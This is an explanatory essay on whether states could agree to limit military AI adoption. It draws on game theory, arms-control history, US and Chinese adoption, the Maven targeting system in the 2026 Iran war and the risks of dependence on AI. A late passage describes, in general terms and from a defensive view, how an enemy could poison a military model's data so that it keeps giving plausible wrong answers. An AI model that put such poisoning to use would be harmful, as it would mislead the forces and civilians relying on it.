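# Game-theoretic arguments for coordinated limits on military AI adoption

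## What does it mean for a state to adopt military AI, and what could be limited?

Military AI adoption means using artificial intelligence in a state's armed forces and in the parts of government that serve them. States compete over it, and *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two opposing risks. A military can be too slow to take up a technology that wins battles, or it can bet early on one that does not yet work. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, applies because how much AI a state needs depends partly on how much its rivals use, and because one state's systems can endanger its neighbours as well as itself. Rivals might therefore all gain from agreed limits. It is harder to say whether they could keep to them, and the answer depends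 a good deal on what they would be limiting.

A state adopts military AI when it buys or adapts a system, tests it, trains people to use it and reorganises the work around it. Private companies do most of the development, meaning the building of more capable systems, and years can pass before a military adopts what they build. Paul Scharre of CNAS, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that the leading American and Chinese laboratories were perhaps six to twelve months apart. He put the US military five years behind the frontier on a charitable view, and maybe ten. If so, a year's lead in development matters little for military use. Scharre compares AI with the tank and the aeroplane, for which working out how to use them mattered more than having them first.

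That lag probably now varies by use. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, offers its whole workforce commercial models from American companies through a platform called GenAI.mil, according to its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). The delay may be down to months for desk work, but it is likely longer for a weapon that has to pass trials.

The effect of a limit depends on whether it applies to developing AI or to adopting it. A cap on training larger models would still let armed forces field existing ones, and a promise to keep AI out of some military task would not restrict what laboratories develop. Restraint here means that a state adopts less military AI than it could field.

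### From office work to nuclear command

Military uses of AI differ in how much people hand over to the machine. They hand over relatively little in office work. CNAS mentions algorithms that help with recruiting and promotion, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes money for AI in maintenance and manufacturing. A person can normally check the output before anyone acts on it, and most mistakes waste time or money.

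In intelligence analysis, software sorts images and intercepts or drafts reports. The analyst still decides what to conclude, but only from the material the software presents. Software has a larger role in target selection, where it proposes what to strike and a human approves or refuses. The US military's Maven Smart System supports target selection, and the Department of War is seeking $2.3 billion for it and a companion network in fiscal 2027.

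An autonomous weapon picks and attacks its target without further human approval. Scharre told Rodriguez that militaries have had narrow versions since the 1980s, in the form of air-defence systems with an automated mode that people switch on when missiles come in too fast for a human to respond. These systems have had accidents, including one in 2003, when a Patriot system hit friendly forces. The drones over Ukraine were still mostly under remote control when Scharre spoke. Over several decades, he expects swarms of thousands of drones that coordinate with one another and that people direct only loosely.

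Scharre expects AI adoption to be fastest in cyber operations, which need no hardware at the front. Malware has long copied itself from machine to machine, but human programmers wrote each new variant of Conficker, a worm that once spread across much of the internet. Malware that revised itself in response to defenders would automate that work too.

States could also use AI in nuclear warning and command. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, saw a warning system report five American missiles and correctly decided that it was wrong, partly because a real attack would have been much larger. An AI in his place could not have been trained or tested on a real surprise attack. The Soviet Union did build a system somewhat like this in the 1980s, called VRYAN, which gathered supposed signs of an American first strike, such as stocks in blood banks. KGB agents, whose superiors rewarded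 them for sending reports, filled it with bogus data.

The order is rough because it ranks the uses by what a state gives up if it delegates fully, which it need not do. A nuclear warning system can be one of several sources for a human commander, and a state that uses a cyber tool only to flag intrusions delegates very little. A state chooses the use and the degree of delegation separately, so an agreement could restrict either.

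### An adoption competition

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argues that this rivalry is not an arms race, though headlines often call it one. In his view, AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile, and military spending on it is too small to qualify. Scharre uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as simultaneous, abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more nations, caused by military rivalry. By Wallace's figures, military spending normally grows 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for fiscal 2020, or about 0.7 percent of the total.

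In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at about 1 percent, again drawing on Bloomberg's work, and said that this was "not even a priority", despite what defence leaders claimed. He prefers to speak of an adoption competition, in which both countries will have roughly the same technology and compete over which military can organise itself to use it well.

In its newest budget request, for fiscal 2027, the Department of War asks for $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, about 4 percent of the $1.45 trillion total. But $46 billion of that would pay for computing infrastructure and sits in a separate $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by simple majority. Without the $46 billion, the share falls back to about 1 percent of the regular budget. The package now looks unlikely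 to pass. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that the White House budget director acknowledged this in December 2026 but insisted that "different vehicles" could still deliver the full defence total.

Drone funding raises a similar doubt. The Department of War wants $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems in 2027. A year earlier, it sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The request has grown about fourfold, though the categories may not match exactly. Most of this money is also in the reconciliation package.

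Scharre's argument still holds given these figures, though by a narrower margin than in 2021. Total US defence funding rose about 17 percent in fiscal 2026, before inflation, and the 2027 request would add another 44 percent. Wallace had this kind of growth in mind, but his definition of an arms race requires abnormal growth on both sides at once, and most of the American increase would go to things other than AI. The department itself nevertheless writes of winning "the AI arms race".

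A spending test is also a poor guide to how far adoption has gone. Software is cheap compared with ships and aircraft, so a military could hand over much of its work to AI for 1 percent of its budget. The percentage is still relevant to whether there is an arms race in Wallace's sense.

### What a limit can restrict

A ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, in the view of CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), because the technology is so widely available and has countless civilian uses. Limits on particular applications are more plausible. Past agreements took hold at different stages in the life of a weapon. Nonproliferation rules keep the underlying technology out of reach, the landmine ban forbids producing or stockpiling the weapon, other treaties cap numbers, and others again govern use in war. For AI adoption the later stages matter most, and an agreement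 could restrict:

- **A use.** States could keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, for instance.
- **A degree of delegation.** Software may propose targets, say, but a human has to approve each strike.
- **A quantity.** This would be a ceiling on the number of autonomous drones. It would cut directly against current US plans: ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports an aim of going from thousands of autonomous systems to hundreds of thousands and eventually millions.
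- **A testing standard.** No system enters service until it has passed agreed trials. This would address Scharre's worry that states in a hurry will field systems before they are safe.
- **A place of deployment.** States could keep autonomous vessels out of a disputed strait, much as the Seabed Treaty keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor.

Limits can also take different forms. Treaties are legally binding, but even a non-binding political statement can help a rival predict what a state will do. Some limits develop from state practice into customary law. Others are tacit, with both sides holding back without a written agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union apparently did with neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons. A state can also adopt a limit alone, as Germany did in the First World War when it withdrew its sawback bayonet after reports that British and French troops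 were torturing and killing soldiers who carried one.

*Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of races that did not end in war, compares unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as ways of getting a rival to slow down. Uncertainty complicates all three, because states have imperfect intelligence about each other, misrepresent their aims, and may misread signals or fail to control their own forces.

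### Cooperation between potential enemies

The most widely used definition of arms control, which Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave in 1961, is military cooperation between potential enemies to avoid a war that neither wants, hold down the costs and risks of their competition, and limit the violence if war comes. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) quotes them as saying that the military relation between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition", and that both sides share an interest in these goals.

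This does not require friendship, or even fewer weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, from the same year, expresses the idea in game-theoretic terms by describing preparation for war as a nonzero-sum activity. This means that one side's gain need not be the other's loss, and both can gain or lose together. Donald Brennan, who edited a rival volume in 1961, added the useful test that controls should remove more danger than they introduce.

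States with such interests in common may still fail to act on them. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that this is because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but a British navy large enough to protect the country's shipping could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, whatever Britain intended. This can happen even when no state is aggressive. Scharre sees the same mechanism in automation, where one state speeds up its reactions to protect itself and its rivals feel they have to automate to keep up.

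Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether observers can tell offensive weapons and postures from defensive ones. When defence has the advantage and looks different from offence, a state can protect itself without alarming others. When offence has the advantage and the two look alike, even states that are content with what they have will arm against each other, and in a crisis each has a reason to strike first. If offence has the advantage but is recognisable, a peaceful state can at least show its intentions by what it buys. If defence has the advantage but looks like offence, arming still causes alarm, though both sides may be secure at the same time.

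AI is hard to place on either scale. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on drone boats and sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions, which seems to favour the attacker. On land, Scharre told Rodriguez, drones spot any force that gathers for an assault, and the front has hardly moved. Outsiders can count tanks and aircraft, but they cannot easily judge whose swarming algorithm is better. It must be at least as hard to tell whether an algorithm is meant for offence or defence.

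### Two games in one table

Game theory makes such situations precise by listing each side's choices and ranking the outcomes. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that did something like this for a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off than before. The balance therefore favoured building. Jervis remarks that the memorandum left out the case in which neither side built, which strongly biased the analysis.

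The table below includes that fourth case. To "defect" is the theory's word for not cooperating, which here means adopting AI beyond the limit. Each cell gives the payoffs, numbers for how each player values the outcome, with A's first and B's second. They run from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst and show only the order of preference. (Jervis prints the same rankings with 1 as the best.)

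| | Prisoner's dilemma: B restrains itself | Prisoner's dilemma: B defects | Stag hunt: B restrains itself | Stag hunt: B defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if B restrains itself, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1 by restraining itself and 2 by defecting. Defection is better for A in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get from mutual restraint. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either player could go from 3 to 4 by defecting.

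The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may leave to chase a rabbit. In this game, A does best by matching B's choice. If B restrains itself, A gets 4 from restraint and 3 from defection. If B defects, A gets 2 from defection and 1 from restraint. Neither side has a dominant strategy, and the game has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual defection. States that all prefer mutual restraint can still end up in mutual defection because they doubt one another.

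For each player, the two games differ only in where the 3 and the 4 appear. Their positions show whether a state would rather be the only one to exceed the limit or have both sides stay within it. That preference depends on the states and their situation, so we can't determine it from the table.

The two games differ somewhat less when they are repeated. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma the only rational choice is to defect, but Jervis points out that this no longer holds if the players expect to meet again indefinitely. He says the same conditions make mutual restraint more likely in both games: larger gains from it, a smaller loss for a state that restrains itself while the other cheats, smaller gains from cheating, greater losses from mutual defection, and a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate. He thinks fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma most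 strongly. A state that could survive a rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does before responding, but one that could not may defect even if it trusts the other side a great deal.

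## What does a state lose by adopting AI too slowly?

A state that could not survive a rival's cheating has good reason not to limit its own use of AI, so the prospects for restraint depend partly on how much a state loses by adopting slowly. Under-adoption means using less AI, or using it later, than a state's own security would justify. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, thinks his department has a history of under-adoption. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes his call for rapid adoption across the entire workforce.

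### What delay costs an armed force

The most obvious loss is time. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, American commanders realised that their drones and other aircraft were in danger, and that people took 20 to 30 minutes to get top-secret intelligence about threats into a cockpit. A small team used AI to automate most of the work, including the conversion to a lower classification, and cut the delay to two or three seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft", according to Military Times' *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (2026). He did not say how many, and Iran reportedly still destroyed about 24 Reaper drones. But his claim is easy to believe, because a warning about a missile battery only helps if it arrives before the aircraft does.

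AI can also speed up planning. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that in 2025 wargames, two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battle problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The officer in charge said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. But 300 options are far more than a commander could read, so the benefit depends on how well the software ranks them.

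A state that adopts AI slowly may also struggle with the volume of intelligence it collects. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites a 2022 estimate by an executive of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Maven uses computer-vision models to scan imagery first and mark possible targets. The user picks one on a map that combines feeds from many separate systems. The software then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it, and the user can order the strike from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than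 a war, but a rival without such software would still need many more analysts.

Experience may be the hardest thing for a late adopter to make up. Palantir, which builds Maven, says its number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years, and CSIS puts the current number at roughly 80,000. These users are learning what the software gets wrong, which a late adopter's staff would still have to learn.

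Lizka Vaintrob argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, that if AI improves faster than linearly, a fixed delay in adoption produces a growing gap in capability. Suppose capability doubles every year and one military is always two years behind. When the leader is at 4, the follower is at 1, and two years later they are at 16 and 4. The difference has grown from 3 to 12, but the ratio is still four to one. The follower's position therefore gets worse only if the difference decides battles rather than the ratio, and it isn't clear which is closer to the truth for military AI.

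### Does it matter to be first?

A state can avoid falling far behind without being first. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how a military innovation spreads, and who gains from it, depend on how much money and organisational change it requires. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. An innovation requires a lot of money when its hardware is expensive and has no civilian market to share the cost. It requires a lot of organisational change when a military has to recruit and train different people and rethink its purpose. Horowitz expects militaries to handle organisational change better if they experiment a lot, define their purpose broadly and are fairly young, since old organisations tend to accumulate people who can block change.

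The theory predicts different winners for different innovations. Rich, established powers gain most from innovations that are expensive but require little organisational change. If an innovation is cheap but disruptive, newcomers may gain, because an established military can easily afford it and still fail to reorganise. A first mover keeps its lead longest when an innovation is both expensive and disruptive, because few others can follow. Even then, it has to reorganise. Britain had the first aircraft carriers, at the end of the First World War, but its navy continued to treat aircraft mainly as support for battleships. The American and Japanese navies made carriers the centre of their fleets and overtook it.

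By this standard, AI looks relatively cheap but organisationally demanding. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that commercially driven AI would probably spread quickly among militaries, making a first mover's advantage hard to keep, while AI built specifically for war would spread more slowly. Foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, have strengthened his prediction about commercial AI. As a Harvard study group notes in the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a small state that could never afford to train such a model can license one.

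This fits Scharre's comparison of AI with the tank and the aeroplane, where finding the best use mattered more than having the machine first. A recent American failure fits it too, whether or not the technology counts as AI. Iran's Shahed attack drones cost $20,000 to $50,000 each, a fraction of the price of the missiles that American forces use against them. Ukraine offered Washington its battle-tested defences nearly seven months before the drones began to test America's, but the Trump administration dismissed the offer, according to NDTV's *US' "Tactical Error" Ahead Of Iran War As It Dismissed Ukraine's Plan*, which cites Axios. On 1 March 2026 a drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. Within days the United States was asking Ukraine for help, according to Military Times' *Pentagon acknowledges tough quest to counter Iranian drones* (2026).

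The UnPopulist's *Pete Hegseth Fired Pentagon Officials Who Warned of Impending Iranian Drone Attacks*, an opinion piece, quotes reporting in The Atlantic that senior officers had repeatedly urged commanders to deploy the cheap Ukrainian interceptors. The Pentagon denies this. If the officers' account is right, the richest military in the world failed to adopt something it could easily afford.

Even if Scharre is right, delay still does some harm. Ukraine learned how to stop Shaheds because Russia fired thousands of them at it. A military that waits for others to discover the best use of AI can copy their methods, but its officers will have had no practice. Early trials therefore seem more valuable than early mass purchases. If so, a limit on fielding systems would harm a state less than a limit that also banned experiments.

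### Speed as policy in Washington and Beijing

The US government has drawn a stronger conclusion. In a January 2026 memorandum setting out the Department of War's AI strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He does not define alignment, which usually means getting an AI system to do what people intend.

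Hegseth's orders call for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" is to meet monthly with the power to waive any requirement not in statute. He lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. He asks for figures on deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but not for separate figures on errors.

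Hegseth does not estimate either of the risks he compares. The memorandum applies the same principle to AI office assistants and to software that helps choose targets. His judgement could be right for office assistants, whose mistakes a person can usually catch, but wrong for targeting software.

Much less is public about China. According to the Belfer Center report, its government affirmed "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, in 2020 as part of Xi Jinping's plan to modernise the People's Liberation Army by 2035. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the state ties civilian AI companies to the armed forces, and the law requires companies to cooperate with the security services on request. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations automatically.

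Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined nearly 350 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020, and estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The contracts are now six years old, and they show what the military bought rather than how well its units use it, which matters more in Horowitz's theory. This uncertainty probably adds to the pressure for speed in Washington, because a government that does not know how far its rival has got cannot tell whether it is adopting AI too slowly, and may well prefer to err on the fast side.

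### Maven and the war with Iran

The largest trial of military AI so far is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. With help from the Maven system, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Senior officials said Maven had helped identify the most important targets and match weapons to them.

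One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the southern city of Minab, where two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds while children were in class. Death counts range from just over 150 to more than 170, including at least 120 children. President Trump at one point blamed Iran, but a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

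*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a series of smaller failures, as described by officials involved in the full inquiry. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and satellite pictures from 2018 show a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site was therefore entered into Maven as a military facility, and Maven included it in the recommended targets for the first day.

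The administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, which left little time for checking. Staff in earlier wars had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven did much of that work in minutes. Some people at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected the software to flag outdated intelligence. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

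Sources disagree about how much of this to blame on AI. The officials said that some personnel had relied too heavily on Maven. Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. GZERO Media argues that people blame AI even where nobody has shown that the military used it, and that outdated intelligence was the likely cause. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

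These accounts are mostly compatible. Software can recommend a target based on a false record, and a person can then approve it. A slower process would have given people more chances to notice the playground, but human analysts had also missed the false record during years of slow, ordinary work. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, without any significant use of AI. Speed seems to have made the error at Minab harder to catch, but not to have created it. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already found some anomalies. At least part of the danger, then, came from how the military used the system.

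It is also disputed whether the speed achieved anything. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan argues that it did. She cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who says that the United States met its military objectives in less than 40 days and that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. But she warns that analysts need to know when to question the AI.

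However, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) found no decisive result nine months into the war. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass the Strait of Hormuz. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) concludes that strategic air power failed yet again, even with AI's help.

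Brennan and the critics are largely measuring different things. The war is good evidence that AI lets a military find and strike more targets per day, but poor evidence that doing so makes an enemy accept terms. It also cannot show how much of the early success was due to Maven, since the United States would have had overwhelming air power without it. Iran was much the slower side, yet it kept fighting with cheap drones. That counts against the claim, made by a speaker at a Palantir event and quoted in Al-Monitor (2026), that a system that cuts the targeting process from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. The war is least informative about the case that worries Washington most, an opponent whose targeting software is as fast as its own.

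### Civilian government

Vaintrob is mainly concerned with the civilian side of the US government, which has adopted AI more slowly. When she wrote, the Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts. She expects advanced AI to produce technically complex, fast-moving crises, and thinks an agency without its own AI tools may not understand such a crisis in time. The agency could not quickly add those tools once a crisis began, because procurement, training and changes to old computer systems all take time.

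She also fears that the government will lose control over AI companies. Officials who lack expertise can't easily judge a supplier's product, compare it with others or check the company's claims. She thinks delay now makes rushed adoption more likely later. After a conspicuous failure, agencies would skimp on testing and security when the systems were more capable, and therefore more dangerous, and when there were fewer companies to bargain with.

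Critics answer that dependence could make regulation less likely, since officials would be restricting tools they rely on themselves. Vaintrob partly concedes this, because she lists weaker oversight among the risks of adoption. Critics also say that AI regulation is held back by a lack of will, which better software won't fix. This is a good point, but a government that orders companies to test their models also needs people and tools to check whether they have done it. A third objection is that government contracts give AI companies more money to speed up development, but private customers and investors matter far more to these companies than the government does. The critics have a stronger objection, which is that Vaintrob gives no evidence for her claim that gradual adoption is much safer than a sudden rush. She gives only reasons, such as the time it leaves for testing and building expertise.

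Federal adoption has sped up since. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) draws on the lists of AI uses that agencies have to publish:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies reporting | 21 | – | 41 |
| Reported uses | about 700 | about 2,100 | more than 3,600 |
| Share from large agencies | – | 69% | 76% |

Agencies report their own figures, and clearer instructions probably account for some of the growth. Of the projects whose stage is known, nearly 60 percent were still pilots or had not yet been deployed. Expertise remains scarce, and since the start of 2025 the government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI skills. Contractors were involved in 72 percent of the deployed systems for which agencies disclosed the origin, which supports Vaintrob's concern about reliance on companies.

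Reported government uses of AI grew fivefold in two years, and more than 85 percent of the deployed systems that agencies class as high-impact lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages their risks. These figures suggest that a government can adopt AI hastily even without a crisis, but they do not show whether it has caught up with the private sector at all.

### Absolute and relative loss

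Vaintrob also warns that other countries may see American adoption as a threat and speed up theirs, which could start "an increasingly reckless automation race". This complicates her case, because the United States would lose some of its gains from moving faster as those countries caught up. By the same reasoning, it would lose less by slowing down if they slowed down too.

An absolute loss is a benefit that a state gives up whatever its rival does. A relative loss is the disadvantage of having less AI than the rival. A simple formula separates them. If *a* is state A's level of adoption and *b* is state B's, the value of adoption to A, before counting any harm it does, is

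V = f(*a*) + g(*a* − *b*)

Here f is what A gets from its own AI regardless of B, and g is what A gets from being ahead, which is zero when the two are level and negative when A is behind. Suppose they start level, each unit of adoption is worth 2 in itself, and each unit of lead is worth 3. If A alone cuts back by one unit, it loses 2 + 3 = 5. If both cut back by one unit, the gap stays at zero and each loses only 2. A state therefore loses much less when its rival also cuts back, but it still loses something, so an agreement is worth having only if it spares each side more harm than that.

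The relative loss disappears only if both sides slow down by the same amount. Slowing equally also preserves any existing lead, which the side that is behind may not accept. An agreement between two states also doesn't slow anyone else. Conley's tool protected American aircraft from Iranian fire. If the United States and China had agreed to do without such tools, the aircraft's crews would have waited half an hour for a warning, even if China had complied.

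The loss from adopting fast targeting late is largely relative. Against a major rival, fast targeting is valuable mainly because it lets a state act first, so if both sides took hours over a target list instead of minutes, neither would gain on the other. Most civilian uses involve hardly any relative loss. A disabled American veteran would not get a benefits decision any sooner because China had also agreed to adopt AI slowly, so the two governments would gain little from extending a limit to civilian uses.

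## When does dependence on AI make a state easier to defeat?

A state that adopts AI fast enough to keep up with its rivals can still become easier to defeat. This happens if its people become so dependent on AI that they can no longer do their work adequately without it. An enemy can then disable much of the force by disabling the AI. In CNAS's *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider called this problem the capability/vulnerability paradox, because the technology that makes a military more effective also makes it a better target. Her report is about digital networks, but most of its argument also applies to AI.

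### How a force loses its fallback

Schneider sorts militaries by how much they need their networks. A digitally independent force hardly uses any. It has trouble coordinating over long distances, but it gives a hacker very little to attack. An enabled force fights better with its networks but can carry on without them. If one of its radar stations stops receiving targets from elsewhere, for example, the crew can still find targets with the station's own equipment. A dependent force can no longer carry on without its networks. Schneider thought in 2016 that few states, if any, were completely dependent, but that the United States, Britain and increasingly China were moving that way.

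Her main example is the radar that guides an anti-aircraft missile. Crews need a lot of training to use the analogue version because its display is hard to read, and headquarters can pass it only a few targets. The digital version has a simple display, receives targets over the network and counters jamming automatically. For the SA-3 missile, the advertised chance of a kill rises from 50 percent to between 72 and 99 percent. But the upgrade also lets an enemy attack the radar through its network, software or outsourced hardware, and crews who have trained only on the digital version may be unable to recognise a deception and override it.

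### When dependence pays

The following numbers are invented for illustration. They give the fighting value of two versions of the same force, where *p* is the chance that an enemy disables its systems.

| | Systems intact | Systems disabled | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent force | 100 | 30 | 100 − 70*p* |
| Enabled force | 80 | 65 | 80 − 15*p* |

The dependent force is worth more on average when 100 − 70*p* is greater than 80 − 15*p*, or when *p* is below 20/55, about 36 percent. The 20 is the dependent force's advantage when everything works, and the 55 is that advantage plus its disadvantage of 35 when its systems fail.

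This calculation treats *p* as a fixed risk, but an enemy decides whether to attack, and it gains more by attacking a dependent force. Suppose the enemy loses 10 on the same scale whenever it attacks, and the attack succeeds with probability *q*. Attacking the dependent force is worthwhile if 70*q* is more than 10, which requires *q* to be above 14 percent, while attacking the enabled force requires *q* to be above 67 percent. Between those figures the enemy leaves the enabled force alone, which keeps its full value of 80. Dependence is then better only if 100 − 70*q* is more than 80, so the limit falls from 36 percent to about 29.

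### Why both sides might strike first

Now suppose the rival's force is worth 50. It would lose to a dependent force worth 100, but would have the advantage if it could first cut that force to 30. In a crisis, the rival therefore has a strong reason to attack the networks before the fighting starts. The same attack would leave an enabled force at 65, still stronger than the rival.

The stronger state can work this out too. If it waits, it may have to fight with its own force reduced to 30, but if it destroys the rival's means of attack first, it keeps its 100. Schneider concludes that both sides have an incentive to move first, even though one is far stronger and even if neither wants a war.

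She compares this with oil. Engines made armed forces much more powerful, but they left states without their own oil vulnerable to anyone who could cut off the supply. In 1941 an American embargo threatened to immobilise the Japanese navy, which weighed heavily in Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor. The analogy supports only part of her argument, because Japan was both the dependent and the weaker side. Its attack shows that dependence can push a state to strike first, but not that a much stronger state would do so.

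The stronger side's incentive to strike first is also less certain in theory, because striking first helps only if it removes the threat. An air force can bomb a jammer or an anti-satellite missile, but not malicious code that the enemy has copied to many places or already planted in the network. Schneider, in *The capability/vulnerability paradox and military revolutions*, attributes the danger to dependence combined with adversaries able to exploit it. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) likewise argues that cyber capabilities escalate crises only under some geopolitical conditions.

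Leaders' beliefs about a weapon may matter as much as what it can do. Schneider's *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* describes wargames in which players on the brink of nuclear war received a cyber weapon to use against the enemy's nuclear command system. Although they were told that its effects were uncertain, players routinely overestimated it, which made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely, especially among players who knew little about nuclear strategy.

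### What AI adds

Enemies were jamming signals and planting false information long before AI, but a force that uses AI depends on more things. Annett and Giordano list the integrity of the data and the reliability of the model alongside the information infrastructure that Schneider wrote about. With AI, failures can also spread further and be harder to notice. Kunertova (2026), by contrast, argues in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability, only more room for human error.

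Errors spread further when many units use the same model. Suppose three headquarters use different systems, each of which mistakes a certain decoy for a real missile launcher 10 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, all three make the mistake together once in 1,000 cases. If they share one model, they may all make it once in 10 cases. The average number of mistakes is the same, but when all three make the mistake together, no headquarters has a conflicting result that could reveal it.

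The Pentagon came close to this arrangement. Its research chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September 2026 that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The model was Anthropic's Claude, the first to run on classified military networks. Michael was mainly worried that a single model might fall behind its competitors, rather than fail everywhere at once. There seems to be no public case yet of one model failing across a whole armed force in wartime. The closest precedent in Schneider's report involves ordinary software. US Navy testers broke undetected into the system that manages maintenance for the F-35 fighter, and she warns that such an attack could ground a fleet that has no manual backup.

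An enemy could also tamper with the data or the model. Schneider and Macdonald (2021), in *The Information Technology Counter-Revolution*, warned that the US military was not ready for an enemy that poisoned its data sources or attacked the algorithms that analyse them. Poisoning can be harder to detect than a lost communications link, because a poisoned model can keep producing plausible answers. There is little public evidence that anyone has done this to a military system in war. But an outdated record put the school in Minab on a target list, so a false record planted by an enemy could presumably do the same.

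Such an attack would be difficult to detect because the Pentagon apparently does not know its software's normal error rate, so it would struggle to notice that an enemy had raised it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that in 2024 Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These are the latest public figures, and Maven may well have improved since, but Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody can tell how many of its identifications in the Iran war were correct.

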